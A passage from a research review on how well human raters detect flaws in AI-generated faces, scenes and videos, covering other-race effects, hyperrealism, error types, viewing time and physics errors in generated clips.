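No children took part as viewers, so the result might only reflect the children's faces being more alike. A second experiment makes that less likely, because the advantage for adult faces disappeared when the photographs were shown upside down, which does not change how much they differ from each other.

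With older faces, the viewer's own age seems to matter less. Short and Mondloch (2013), in *Aging Faces and Aging Perceivers*, gave viewers aged 18–25 and 63–87 the two tasks that Zhou and colleagues later adapted. Both age groups were better at picking the normal face when the faces were young than when they were old. Neither group was worse with old faces when asked which face was more expanded. Zhou and colleagues suspect that older people keep an advantage for young adult faces because such faces dominate their early experience. If they are right, hiring older raters would not be enough to correct a blind spot for errors in old faces, and the HPDv2 and HPDv3 raters, most of whom were under 40, would be no worse at spotting those errors than older raters.

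Not all results agree. Verdichevski and Steeves tested 58 people for *Own-age and own-sex biases in recognition of aged faces* and found that older participants were better than younger ones at judging whether two pictures of aged faces showed the same person. Women also did better than men on female faces. But all the pictures were blends of young and old photographs of just ten people, which is too few to establish an own-sex effect.

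The evidence on race has gaps too. The studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Shoura and colleagues compared only East Asian and White people, so their figures may not hold for other groups. Soto and Martin (2026), in *Independent Control of Race and Identity Information Reveals the Hidden Structure*, point out that race and individual identity vary together in most sets of test photographs, so researchers cannot tell which facial properties cause the effect.

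### Familiarity makes distortions look wrong

Noticing a defect may not change a rater's vote unless the defect also makes the picture less appealing. Diel and Lewis (2022), in *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions*, measured both reactions. They used photographs of five celebrities well known in Britain but hardly known in Germany, and five for whom the reverse was true, so each picture was familiar to one half of the 66 participants and new to the other. They moved the eyes further apart and the mouth lower in four steps, and showed every version both upright and upside down.

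Participants first rated how eerie, creepy, strange and repulsive each face looked. The ratings rose with the distortion, and rose faster for upright or familiar faces. At the strongest distortion, upright familiar faces received higher ratings than upright unfamiliar ones. Participants then saw two versions of a face, separated by a different face, and said whether the versions were identical. Fewer participants mistook different versions for identical ones when the faces were upright, especially when the versions differed more.

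The benefit of familiarity was less certain in this second task. It was significant across all the data, but not when Diel and Lewis compared familiar and unfamiliar upright faces at each level of distortion. The experiment supports the idea that familiarity sharpens perception, but it does not measure the other-race effect, because knowing a particular celebrity's face is different from having seen many faces of a group.

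A second experiment, with 42 participants, added cartoon characters and stylised versions of the photographs. Distortions made realistic faces more unpleasant than stylised ones. A generator might therefore lose more votes for a malformed face in a photographic style than for the same face in a drawing.

To test whether experience itself causes the reaction, researchers need to control that experience from the start, which is impossible with human faces. Diel and Lewis (2022), in *The deviation-from-familiarity effect*, used greebles, which are invented, computer-drawn objects with a body and four protruding parts. Greebles come in families and differ in the shapes of their parts. The researchers randomly assigned 21 students to learn the names of 30 greebles and their families for about an hour a day over five days, while 24 others had no training. All the students then rated normal greebles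 and versions with three of the four parts in the wrong place.

Untrained students rated the distorted greebles only 0.14 standard deviations more uncanny than the normal ones, compared with 1.2 for trained students. The untrained students also did not rate the distorted greebles as stranger or weirder. They did not know where the parts belonged, so they had no reason to prefer the correct version. A rater who has seen few faces of a certain kind may have the same problem, but to a lesser degree, because all human faces share a basic layout.

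More experience with a kind of face does not always make people better at telling such faces apart. Cheetham, Suter and Jancke (2014), in *Perceptual discrimination difficulty and familiarity in the Uncanny Valley*, blended computer-made avatars with photographs of men in equal physical steps and asked 49 students to tell neighbouring blends apart. The students found this harder among the clearly human faces than among the clearly artificial ones, even though they had far more experience of human faces. People may treat small variations as unimportant once a face clearly looks human. If so, raters could overlook small errors in a generated face, whatever group it belongs to.

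All the facial distortions in these experiments came from image-editing software. A set increase in the distance between the eyes is easier to measure than an image generator's irregular mistakes, and the results may not carry over to subtler faults in skin, hair or teeth.

### Reconstructing what viewers perceive

In two studies, University of Toronto researchers tried to show what viewers miss when they look at faces of another race. In the first, *Visualizing the Other-Race Effect with GAN-based Image Reconstruction* (Shoura, Walther and Nestor, 2024), 106 East Asian and White participants judged how similar pairs of faces looked. The faces came from StyleGAN2, an image generator that represents each face as a point in an internal space. Faces close together in this space also tended to look similar to people, so the researchers could use the similarity judgments to estimate where a viewer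 would place a face, then generate the face at that point.

The researchers published the full study in 2025. According to its abstract, which Neuroscience News reprinted in *Neural Processing Gaps Explain Other-Race Face Blindness*, the reconstructions were more accurate for own-race faces than for other-race faces in both groups. The other-race reconstructions also looked younger.

Shoura and colleagues used EEG recordings instead of viewers' reports. Participants repeatedly saw 60 photographs of men, half East Asian and half White. For each pair of photographs, the researchers trained software to tell from the recordings which one a participant was seeing. The easier this was, the further apart they placed the two faces in a face space. They then rebuilt each face by blending the other photographs of the same race according to the face's position in that space. Each rebuilt face is an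 estimate of the information in the recordings, which may differ from what the participant consciously saw.

As Valentine's theory predicts, own-race faces lay further apart than other-race faces, but only by 2.8% for East Asian participants and 1.4% for White participants. Own-race reconstructions were also more accurate, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance in both groups. The own-race advantage in the brain recordings was significant in the first session but not in the second, so a few hours of seeing the same faces may have reduced it. Participants with a larger other-race effect in the memory test also tended to have a larger one in their brain recordings.

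Another 46 people then compared two reconstructions of the same face, one from each group of participants. They tended to choose the one from other-race viewers as younger, more expressive and more typical of its race. Other-race raters may still notice when a generated face is too young, because if they perceive all faces of a group as younger, this affects photographs and generated images equally and preserves the difference between them. Lost detail is a more serious problem because it can hide that difference.

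*Differences between the perception and the recognition of cross-race faces* (2025) casts doubt on the face-space explanation. White participants recognised own-race faces better but judged them to be more alike than other-race faces, whereas the theory predicts that they would look less alike. Chinese participants judged own-race faces to be less alike but recognised them no better. How similar faces look to people may therefore be a poor guide to how well they perceive them. For image raters, the normality task of Zhou and colleagues is stronger evidence because it measured whether people could tell which face was wrong.

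## Do people miss artificial faces more often when the face belongs to another group?

In a study by Zhou and colleagues, students were worse at picking the undistorted version of a face when it belonged to another racial group. People may therefore also be worse at telling artificial faces from real ones when the faces belong to another group. Researchers have studied this using silicone masks, retouched photographs, generated portraits and deepfake video. The best-controlled experiments used masks, so their results apply to image generators only by analogy. Most of the studies with generated faces did not use a crossed design.

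### Masks in York and Kyoto

Hyper-realistic silicone masks cover the whole head and neck, and some have eyebrows of real human hair. They can be very convincing. After a White man in the United States robbed banks wearing one that made him look Black, six of seven bank tellers picked an innocent Black man out of a photo line-up.

Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2019), in *More human than human*, tested 60 people in York and 60 in Kyoto. On each trial, participants saw two photographs side by side for half a second, one of a real face and one of a mask, and chose the mask. Half of the trials used realistic masks and half used obvious party masks. Each pair showed either Asian or White faces, and each participant saw only own-race pairs or only other-race pairs. The Asian pairs were own-race for the Kyoto group and other-race for the York group, and the White pairs were the reverse. If the Asian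 masks were less well made than the White ones, the difference would therefore affect the own-race and other-race conditions equally.

The task also removes the effect of the criterion. Every pair contained exactly one mask, so people who were quick to suspect masks had no advantage. For a choice between two pictures, sensitivity is

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(P)$$

where $P$ is the proportion of right answers and $z$ is the same function as before.

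With realistic masks, participants chose the wrong picture about a third of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. They took longer on other-race pairs than on own-race pairs (an average of 1.20 seconds compared with 0.98) but did not make significantly more mistakes.

In a second experiment, 120 new participants could look at each pair for as long as they liked. The error rate for realistic masks fell to about 20%, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.2. Participants were again slower with other-race pairs. Sanders and colleagues report that this time accuracy with realistic masks was also five percentage points lower for other-race pairs than for own-race pairs.

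The averages printed in the paper, which combine realistic and party masks, show higher accuracy for other-race pairs (91.0%) than for own-race pairs (88.6%). These averages are incompatible with the five-point drop in accuracy for realistic other-race masks. If participants did five points worse with those masks but 2.4 points better overall, they must have done almost ten points better with other-race party masks. But participants were right about party masks 98.6% of the time, so that gap could be three points at most.

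The two averages were probably swapped by mistake. Swapping them back makes accuracy five points lower for other-race than own-race realistic masks and almost equal for party masks, as the paper reports. The published test statistics also show a larger drop in accuracy from party masks to realistic masks in the other-race condition. If so, participants were right about 83% of the time with realistic own-race masks and 78% with other-race ones, or a d′ of about 1.4 and 1.1.

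The gap is as large as the one Zhou and colleagues found for distorted faces, and it appeared even though participants had unlimited time. But it was only just statistically significant, and the first experiment found no significant gap in accuracy.

### More suspicion is not better detection

An earlier study with the same kind of mask shows how easily other differences between viewers can be mistaken for differences in perception. In *Hyper-realistic face masks*, Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2017) showed 60 students in York and 60 in Kyoto twenty photographs of Western faces, one of which was a mask. None of the students mentioned a mask when asked what they thought of the faces. The researchers then told them one face was a mask and showed all the photographs together. This time, 70% of the York students found it, compared with 45% of those in Kyoto (the paper also gives this figure as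 46.7%).

Students in York found the mask more often than students in Kyoto. This could be an other-race effect, but there were no Asian faces for comparison. Also, 38 of the York students had heard of hyper-realistic masks before the experiment, compared with three in Kyoto. Among students who had not heard of them, 55% in York and about 47% in Kyoto found the mask, so prior knowledge may explain most of the gap.

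The same researchers then ran a crossed experiment outdoors. They asked 407 passers-by on the two campuses about a man sitting on a bench 5 or 20 metres away. The man was Asian or Western, and wore a realistic mask, an obvious mask or no mask. Only two of the 160 people who saw a realistic mask mentioned it without prompting. The researchers then told the passers-by that the man wore a mask in one condition but not in the other, and asked which condition they were in.

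Other-race viewers were more likely than own-race viewers to answer "mask", whether or not the man was wearing one. At 5 metres, 71% of other-race viewers answered "mask" when he wore a realistic mask. When he wore no mask, 22.5% of other-race viewers gave that answer, compared with 2.5% of own-race viewers. Other-race viewers' higher rate of correct "mask" answers therefore doesn't by itself show that people detect masks better on faces of another race.

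Sanders and colleagues therefore attribute the result to a bias towards answering "mask" rather than to better perception. Passers-by on both campuses saw men of another race less often, so they may have been quicker to suspect that such a man was part of an experiment. Raters who rarely see faces from a particular group might be suspicious of those faces for a similar reason.

### How human must a face look to seem alive?

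In everyday images, artificiality is often a matter of degree. For *Real or Artificial?* (2015), Krumhuber, Swiderska and colleagues started with photographs of ten White men. An artist gave each face an artificial-looking skin texture without changing its shape. Software then blended the original and altered versions in equal steps to produce eleven images of each face, from fully artificial (1) to fully human (11).

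In the first experiment, 33 White students in Britain and 44 South Asian students in India rated how alive each face looked, and whether it seemed to have a mind and be able to plan and feel pain. In the second, 66 other students in India rated either the White faces or a matching set of South Asian ones. No British students rated South Asian faces, so the design is only partly crossed.

Ratings rose as the faces became more human, but less steeply for faces from the other group (the out-group). This resembles lower sensitivity, because viewers' answers differ less between artificial and human faces. The researchers also calculated the step at which each rating crossed the middle of the scale. This is similar to a criterion, because it shows how human a face must look before viewers treat it as alive. In the second experiment, the students in India reached this point at step 6.6 for South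 Asian faces and 7.9 for White ones. The difference was significant for all four ratings in that experiment, but in the first experiment it was significant only for the ability to plan.

The curve is flatter mostly because people rated real out-group faces, at the human end, as less alive. In the first experiment, there was only one step at the artificial end where the students in India rated White faces as significantly more alive than the British students did. In the second experiment, there was no such step. The flatter curve therefore does not show that people often mistake artificial out-group faces for living ones.

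Attitudes may also have influenced the threshold. In the first experiment, students in India who scored low on a questionnaire about empathy with other ethnic groups reached the midpoint for "alive" at step 8.9 for White faces, compared with step 6.3 for those who scored high. This suggests that the ratings partly depended on how willing people were to attribute life to out-group faces, and not only on how well they could see the artificial texture.

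### How a poor generator can hide a blind spot

Researchers can show exactly the same flaws to different groups of viewers, whether they use masks, retouched photographs or generated faces. But if a study of generated faces tests only one group of viewers, a difference in detection rates between two groups of faces has two possible causes. The generator may draw one group badly, so that its faces have larger flaws and viewers catch them more often, or viewers may be less sensitive to flaws in that group's faces and catch them less often.

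A simple model shows how the two effects combine:

$$d'_{v,f} = k_{v,f}\, q_f$$

Here $q_f$ is the size of the flaws in generated faces of group $f$, and $k_{v,f}$ is how sensitive viewers from group $v$ are to those flaws. Suppose a generator makes flaws twice as large in faces of group B as in faces of group A, with $q_A = 1$ and $q_B = 2$, and all viewers have a $k$ of 1 for their own group and 0.5 for the other.

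| Sensitivity (d′) in the example | Generated faces of group A | Generated faces of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers from group A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Viewers from group B | 0.5 | 2.0 |

If researchers recruit only viewers from group A, they find the same d′ for both groups of faces, even though the generator draws one group better than the other and the viewers see one group better than the other. A crossed design reveals the problem, because both groups of viewers see the same images and $q$ cancels out when their sensitivities are compared. Viewers from group A are twice as sensitive as viewers from group B on A's faces, but half as sensitive on B's faces.

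Now suppose the developer improves the generator until its faces of group B are as good as its faces of group A. This reduces $q_B$ to 1, and the d′ of A's viewers for B's faces falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Their perception has not changed, but larger flaws no longer compensate for their lower sensitivity. A blind spot may therefore appear only once a generator draws the group fairly well.

Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Misinformation*, apply similar reasoning to deepfakes, meaning here videos in which software has altered a person's face. If the software worked better for some groups, they would expect all viewers to judge videos of those groups less accurately. They showed 2,016 people in the United States two ten-second clips each, from a dataset designed to be balanced by gender, skin tone and age. Participants thought they were judging communication styles. They also guessed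 the age and gender of the person in each clip, and whether that person was White or a person of colour. The researchers explained deepfakes only after this, and then asked which clips were real.

Participants were generally more accurate when the person in the video seemed to match them demographically. Differences in video quality alone would not explain an advantage that depends on the viewer, so this is some evidence that perception plays a role. However, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) notes that participants in that study were right only 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. They also had to answer from memory. And accuracy depends on both sensitivity and the criterion, so the advantage might partly reflect how readily people trusted someone who seemed similar to them.

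### Why White faces fooled people most

In the best-known experiment on generated portraits, from 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid showed 315 people, 73% of them White, a mix of photographs and faces from StyleGAN2. Participants were right 48.2% of the time, no better than chance. They were least accurate with White faces, the opposite of what an other-race effect alone would predict.

*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed these data. Participants had judged 69.5% of the generated White faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the photographed White faces. For faces of other groups, the figures were 50.5% for generated faces and 51.3% for photographs, and the difference was not significant. The paper uses the term "AI hyperrealism" for the result for White faces, meaning that people judge some generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real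 people.

In a new experiment, Miller and colleagues showed White faces from the same set to 124 White adults living in the United States. The participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces human, compared with 51.1% of the real ones. The three faces most often judged human were all generated.

The average d′ was −0.49. The negative value means that viewers could detect a difference between generated and real faces to some extent, but took it as evidence that the generated ones were human. Hyperrealism is therefore different from simply missing a flaw.

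To find out which differences misled them, the researchers had 610 other people rate the faces on 14 qualities, without saying that any were generated. The generated faces seemed better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones, and people in the first experiment had wrongly taken these qualities as signs of a human. They also seemed more attractive and symmetrical, which people had correctly taken as signs of a generated face. But the misleading cues had more influence overall.

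Miller and colleagues suggest that the generator's training data explains why the effect was limited to White faces. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were White, so it may have become especially good at producing typical White faces. Nightingale and Farid had also excluded images with obvious faults, so the experiments tested the generator's better output.

People who made more mistakes about generated faces also tended to be more confident, but in Kim and Kim's study of newer portraits, confident participants did better. Developers should therefore be wary of choosing raters by their confidence.

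None of this shows that White viewers saw flaws in other groups' faces as well as they saw flaws in White faces. In the example above, if three viewers came from group A for every one from group B, the average d′ would be 0.88 for A's faces and 1.25 for B's. Group B's faces would seem easier to detect, even though most viewers were only half as sensitive to flaws in them. The example does not account for negative d′ values, but the same problem applies to the real data.

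Miller and colleagues checked whether White and non-White participants in the 2022 experiment judged the White faces differently, and found no significant difference. A fully crossed comparison would also include both groups' judgments of the non-White faces.

### Diffusion faces of people of colour

Artificial faces of people of colour were also easier to detect in an experiment with a diffusion model. In her doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, *How do the Socio-Cognitive Impacts of Real vs. AI-Generated Facial Expressions*, Lawrence (2025) tested 138 students on faces she had made with Stable Diffusion 2.1 in November 2023. The images showed Asian, Black and White men and women looking angry, fearful, happy or sad.

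Lawrence tried to give the generator an equal chance of producing realistic faces for every group. She tuned a separate version for each of the 24 combinations of race, gender and expression, and started each generated image from a photograph. Two people rated the results for realism, and she used the images that scored best. She left out people in the photographs if none of their generated versions looked realistic.

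Students detected the generated faces well overall, but their sensitivity (d′) was higher for Asian and Black faces than for White ones. The difference was clearest for Asian men, whose generated faces were easier to detect than those of White men in all four expressions. Black women's faces were easier to detect than White women's when fearful, happy or sad, but not when angry. The extra tuning had evidently not made the generator equally good at producing faces from all groups.

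The criterion varied too. Students tended to answer "AI-generated" for most groups but "real" for White men. The differences in d′ are separate from this bias.

Lawrence also compared White students with all other students and found no significant difference in d′. Both groups judged all the faces, so the comparison could have revealed an other-race effect. But it combined Black, Asian, Arab, Indigenous and other students into one group, even though an Asian face is an other-race face for Black students as well as White ones. Lawrence also warns that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference, so this result is weak evidence against one.

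### Hyperrealism does not always replicate

Hyperrealism did not appear in two experiments from 2026. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) showed 54 people White faces from studio photographs and from Generated Photos, a website that sells generated portraits. All images were in greyscale and cropped to the inner face. Participants identified both kinds of face correctly about 65% of the time and had no bias towards either answer.

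Several differences from the earlier studies might explain this. The cropping removed hair and background, which could have helped or misled viewers. Participants had also seen the same faces in two other tasks before judging which were real. In the first task, they rated the generated faces as more attractive than the real ones (4.6 versus 3.6 out of 7), so people do not always take generated faces for real when they find them more attractive.

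In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) used 20 photographs and 20 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. The faces were Black, East Asian, South Asian and White, and each appeared for 2.75 seconds. The 172 participants were right 65.5% of the time, with an average d′ of 0.85 and a bias towards answering "real".

The next table compares how often people judged generated and real faces to be human in these experiments.

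| Faces | Generated faces judged human | Real faces judged human |
|---|---|---|
| White, StyleGAN2 (2022 data, reanalysed by Miller and colleagues) | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Other groups, StyleGAN2 (same data) | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| White, StyleGAN2 (new experiment by Miller and colleagues) | 65.9% | 51.1% |
| White, Generated Photos (Sulimani and colleagues) | 35% | 65% |
| Four groups, Adobe Firefly (Ivory and colleagues) | 43% | 74% |

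The last row comes from figures of 21.3% and 36.8% in the paper. These appear to be percentages of all 40 trials, so the table doubles them to give percentages of the 20 faces of each kind. The figures match the overall accuracy of 65.5% only if they are read this way.

The original finding appeared in two separate samples with StyleGAN2, so these results do not show that it was a fluke, but they do show that hyperrealism is not a general property of generated faces. Participants thought the Firefly faces would stand out in a crowd slightly more than real faces, whereas faces from the older StyleGAN2 had seemed more average than real ones. People who said they relied more on skin smoothness detected the Firefly faces more accurately.

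Ivory and colleagues tested for hyperrealism across all their faces together, so the other groups could have hidden an effect limited to White faces. Sulimani and colleagues used only White faces, which makes their experiment a more direct test. The effect does not seem to have returned with newer generators either. In Kim and Kim's study, participants recognised most of the portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 as generated.

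### The missing crossed study

The generator is the likely cause if viewers of every background have the most trouble detecting artificial White faces, while the viewers themselves are the likely cause if each group has the most trouble with faces of other groups. Two studies hint at which is the case, though neither was designed to test this.

*Subjective Face Recognition Ability Is Linked to Objective Face Memory* (2025) describes tests of a Traditional Chinese questionnaire about face recognition, including one in which 32 participants also judged whether faces were real or synthetic. They were right for 55.0% of South Asian faces, 53.3% of East Asian faces, 50.4% of Black faces and 47.3% of White faces. Only the difference between South Asian and White faces was statistically reliable. Most of the participants were presumably East Asian, but they had no clear advantage with East Asian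 faces. Accuracy was lowest for White faces, as in the mostly White sample of 2022. This is consistent with an effect of the generator, but the evidence is weak because there were few participants and their accuracy was close to chance.

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025) comes closer to a crossed comparison. Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. Both White and non-White participants tended to be more sensitive to non-White synthetic faces. A generator that makes more realistic White faces would produce this pattern in both groups. An other-race effect could still be present, and would make the difference smaller for White viewers than for non-White viewers. The paper gives only descriptive statistics for this comparison, and it divides viewers and faces only into White and non-White.

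No published study appears to have tested how well people from different racial groups detect faces of their own and other groups made by image generators released in 2025 or 2026. The participants in the experiment by Ivory and colleagues included 91 Black and 53 White people, who all judged both Black and White faces, so the data could support a small comparison of this kind. However, the researchers designed the study to compare how well people detect generated faces and voices, and it included only about five generated faces from each group. With so few, one unusually good or bad image could change the result for a whole group.

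## What do people overlook in bodies, scenes and video?

Most generated images show more than a face. They also include hands, clothes, street signs and passers-by, where a generator can make errors that a rater has to check for. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, ran one of the largest experiments on how well people notice such errors. They collected 149 real photographs and generated more than 3,000 images of similar situations with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. They kept 450 of these generated images, which did not look artificial to them at first glance.

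Visitors to a public website saw one image at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. Between February and August 2024, 50,444 people made 749,828 judgments. The main analysis uses 539,749 of these. A second phase tested other images.

Participants correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the photographs. That corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.35, with almost no bias towards either answer. These averages exclude 72 images, nearly all of them generated, that more than 90% of participants judged correctly. With those images included, accuracy on individual generated images ranged from 32% to 99%.

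### More people, more clues?

| Scene | Generated images judged correctly | Photographs judged correctly | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait of one person | 72.7% | 71.1% | 1.16 |
| One person, full body | 77.2% | 75.5% | 1.44 |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% | 1.44 |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% | 1.29 |

Each d′ value is calculated as if a pair of averages were one viewer's scores. Kamali and colleagues conclude that complex scenes are easier to judge because the generator has more chances to make a visible mistake. The figures support this for full bodies compared with portraits. But participants recognised generated candid groups, the most complex scenes, hardly more often than generated portraits.

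The choice of images may explain part of this pattern. Stable Diffusion struggled with groups, so portraits made up 75% of its images but only 30% of those from the other two generators.

People need only one clue to recognise a generated image, so they could also be better at detecting generated images of complex scenes while noticing a smaller share of the errors in them.

### Five kinds of error

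Kamali and colleagues sort the errors into five categories. To see which ones remain in difficult images, they listed every kind of error they found in the 218 generated images that fewer than 80% of participants had recognised as generated. They also used GPT-3.5, a language model, to sort the 34,675 comments in which participants explained why an image looked generated.

| Category | Examples | Share of difficult images | Share of comments |
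|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Extra fingers, an overlong neck | 51.4% | 61% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin, film-like lighting | 39.0% | 30% |
| Functional | Slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that merges into a jacket, garbled lettering | 58.7% | 21% |
| Physical | Shadows in conflicting directions, a mirror image facing the wrong way | 9.2% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | Swimwear at a funeral, wrong details on a Ukrainian uniform | 5.5% | 4% |

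Some of these are not defects in the strict sense, since a camera could record film-like lighting or swimwear at a funeral.

Functional errors were the most common kind in the difficult images, but participants mentioned them much less often than anatomical ones. The two columns are not strictly comparable because people also commented on easier images. Average accuracy was almost the same for images with functional, anatomical or stylistic errors, at 64% to 65%. But accuracy was close to guessing, between 40% and 60%, for about a third of the images with functional errors, compared with 21% to 22% of images with the other two kinds.

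The low figure for physical errors may be an undercount, because the researchers found these errors by eye and may have overlooked inconsistent shadows, as other people do.

### What a longer look reveals

After a participant's first five images, the website randomly assigned each image a viewing limit of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit. Participants correctly identified 72% of both generated images and photographs after 1 second, and 77% after 5 seconds. Accuracy on photographs then levelled off, while accuracy on generated images rose to 80% at 10 seconds and 82% at 20 seconds.

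With one second to look, most viewers mistook 43% of the generated images for real ones. With twenty seconds, that share fell to 17%, and removing the time limit did not reduce it further. For one image, accuracy rose from 27% at one second to 70% at twenty.

Extra viewing time helped people most on images with functional errors. After one second, accuracy was 55% for these images, compared with 59% for images with anatomical errors and 60% for those with stylistic ones. With unlimited time, it improved by 18% for functional errors and 11% for the other two types. Kamali and colleagues explain that functional errors often lie outside the main subject, and that people need to be familiar with the object to notice them.

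Raters in Ma and colleagues' two timed samples spent about three to five seconds per image. Kamali's participants, who were looking for fakes, were still improving at those viewing times.

### Newer generators

Kamali's experiment used generators from 2024 or earlier. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested more recent ones on the kind of photographs people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. They had a language model describe 200 real photographs and gave the descriptions to six generators. Each of 136 participants then judged ten real photographs and ten generated images.

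Participants were right 64.8% of the time. They identified 93.0% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus as synthetic, but only 51.0% of those from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Tan and colleagues describe the last two results as indistinguishable from chance. However, participants called only 35.8% of the photographs synthetic, so they still gave that answer more often for images from these two models. For Gemini-3-Pro-Image, d′ is about 0.33, which is very low but above zero.

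The website displayed the images at a height of 280 to 450 pixels and did not allow zooming. This matches many real websites but hides fine detail. Kim and Kim found that people did worse on phones than on computers, which suggests that display conditions matter.

Participants in this experiment were less accurate when they took longer. The fastest fifth of answers (median 12 seconds) were 72.0% correct, and the slowest fifth (median 123 seconds) were 60.6% correct. This is consistent with Kamali's result, because Tan's participants chose how long to look and probably spent longer on the images they found hardest, whereas Kamali and colleagues assigned viewing times at random. A developer who compares raters' accuracy with their self-chosen viewing times could wrongly conclude that looking longer does not help.

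How hard it is to recognise generated images depends on how they were selected as well as on the generator. Kamali and colleagues took 39 of their generated images and made 482 more from the same prompts, without picking the best. The original, hand-picked images were harder to recognise than 84% of the new ones. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on carefully chosen Midjourney images and difficult photographs, and they were right only 54% of the time. When someone chooses images by eye, the errors that remain are the ones they didn't notice.

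### Why errors in plain view go unseen

People take in few details of a picture without paying attention to them, even though they feel that they see the whole picture at once. One consequence is change blindness, the failure to notice a large change when something interrupts the view. In *To See or Not to See* (1997), Rensink, O'Regan and Clark alternated a photograph with an altered copy, with a brief blank screen between them, until viewers found the difference. Viewers needed about 5 seconds to find a change to something people usually mention when describing the scene, and about 11 seconds to find a change to something they do not mention. Without the blank screen, they needed about one second.

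A rater's eyes also jump between two images, which interrupts the view in a similar way. Raters are therefore most likely to miss differences in background details. But preference pairs usually differ in many ways at once, so the times from this experiment do not apply to them directly.

People also see sharply only near the point of gaze, in an area about as wide as a thumb at arm's length. In *The Limits of Color Awareness during Active, Real-World Vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) removed colour from the outer parts of scenes that people were exploring in virtual reality. Almost a third of viewers failed to notice even when less than 5% of the display was still in colour.

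People compensate by moving their eyes, but they can inspect only a few places in a short time. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of about 12 gaze pauses per five-second clip. At that rate, a rater who spends six to ten seconds on a pair of images would look directly at about 14 to 24 places across both. A small defect elsewhere might never fall in the sharp part of the rater's vision.

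Viewers can miss errors in shadows, reflections and perspective even when they look straight at them, because the errors lie in the relation between distant parts of a picture. For example, a line drawn from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object must lead to the light source. With only one source, all such lines in the picture must meet at a single point. Checking this takes a ruler. Comparing shadow directions by eye is not enough, because perspective makes parallel shadows converge.

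Across seven experiments in *Can People Detect Errors in Shadows and Reflections?*, Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) found that people detected larger errors more often but still performed poorly overall. Farid and Bravo (2010) reported in *Image Forensic Analyses That Elude the Human Visual System* that people are similarly poor at judging shadows, reflections and perspective distortions. Many raters would therefore probably miss the impossible shadows in the park-bench picture.

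### Motion, physics and continuity in video

A video can also contain errors that no single frame reveals, such as a ball that changes colour or a glass that never fills. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Physion-Eval*, tested how well ordinary viewers notice errors of this kind in clips from five generators, including Sora 2, Veo 3.1 Fast and Kling 2.5. Sixteen untrained viewers made over 12,000 judgments about whether the events in a clip looked physically realistic. Half of the clips were real, and the other half were generated clips in which the researchers had already identified clear physical errors. The measure is

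$$J = \pi_R - \pi_G$$

where $\pi_R$ is the share of real clips that viewers judged realistic and $\pi_G$ is the share of generated clips that they judged realistic. If viewers accept 90% of the real clips and J is 25%, they also accept 65% of the clips with errors.

J ranged from 24.9% to 37.1% across generators for third-person clips, and from 48.4% to 61.8% for first-person clips of kitchen tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that generators make more conspicuous errors in first-person clips because they were trained on less footage of that kind and the camera moves more.

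How well viewers noticed errors also depended on the type of event. In third-person clips, they were better at noticing errors in the movement of rigid objects and the bending of solids than errors in optics or heat. In first-person clips, they did best with cutting, breaking and mixing, and worse with friction, heat and flowing liquids or grains. They also noticed errors more easily when events happened quickly.

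The generators may have made smaller errors in optics, so these differences do not prove that people are less sensitive to such errors. Viewers probably miss more than the experiment shows, because the researchers could only test errors they had noticed when selecting the clips.

In a separate part of the study, 90 people with science or engineering degrees looked for physical errors in generated clips played in slow motion. They found at least one in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips. Breaks in continuity over time were among the most common errors in both types. Others included materials that changed in impossible ways and, in first-person clips, objects that did not persist from one moment to the next.

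Eye tracking gives some idea of how viewers miss a break in continuity. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people watched five-second clips, some real and some generated by Veo 3.1. Their task was to describe what happened in the first 20 clips, then to say whether each of the next 20 was generated. They were right 66.4% of the time in the second task.

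In one generated clip, a balloon bursts while a single stick on a nearby apparatus becomes two. People who only had to describe the clip looked mostly at the balloon, while those trying to spot fakes looked more at the sticks. In another clip, an orange ball rolls quickly across the scene while a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown. Viewers who thought this clip was real had looked more at parts of the scene other than the tennis ball. These are only two clips, and viewers may have looked longer at the tennis ball because they had already noticed something odd.

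A preference rater's task lies somewhere between the two, because it involves judging the clip but not hunting for errors.

In the later eye-tracking study, 40 people saw each clip twice before judging it, and were right 78.4% of the time. Their gaze stayed closer on the first viewing than on the second to where a computer model predicted the image itself would draw the eye. One clip shows juice pouring from a dispenser whose level never drops. Viewers first watched the stream, and then looked more at the level. The two studies used different clips, so the higher accuracy may not be due to the second viewing. Still, a developer could easily test asking raters to watch twice.

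### Which scenes get less scrutiny?

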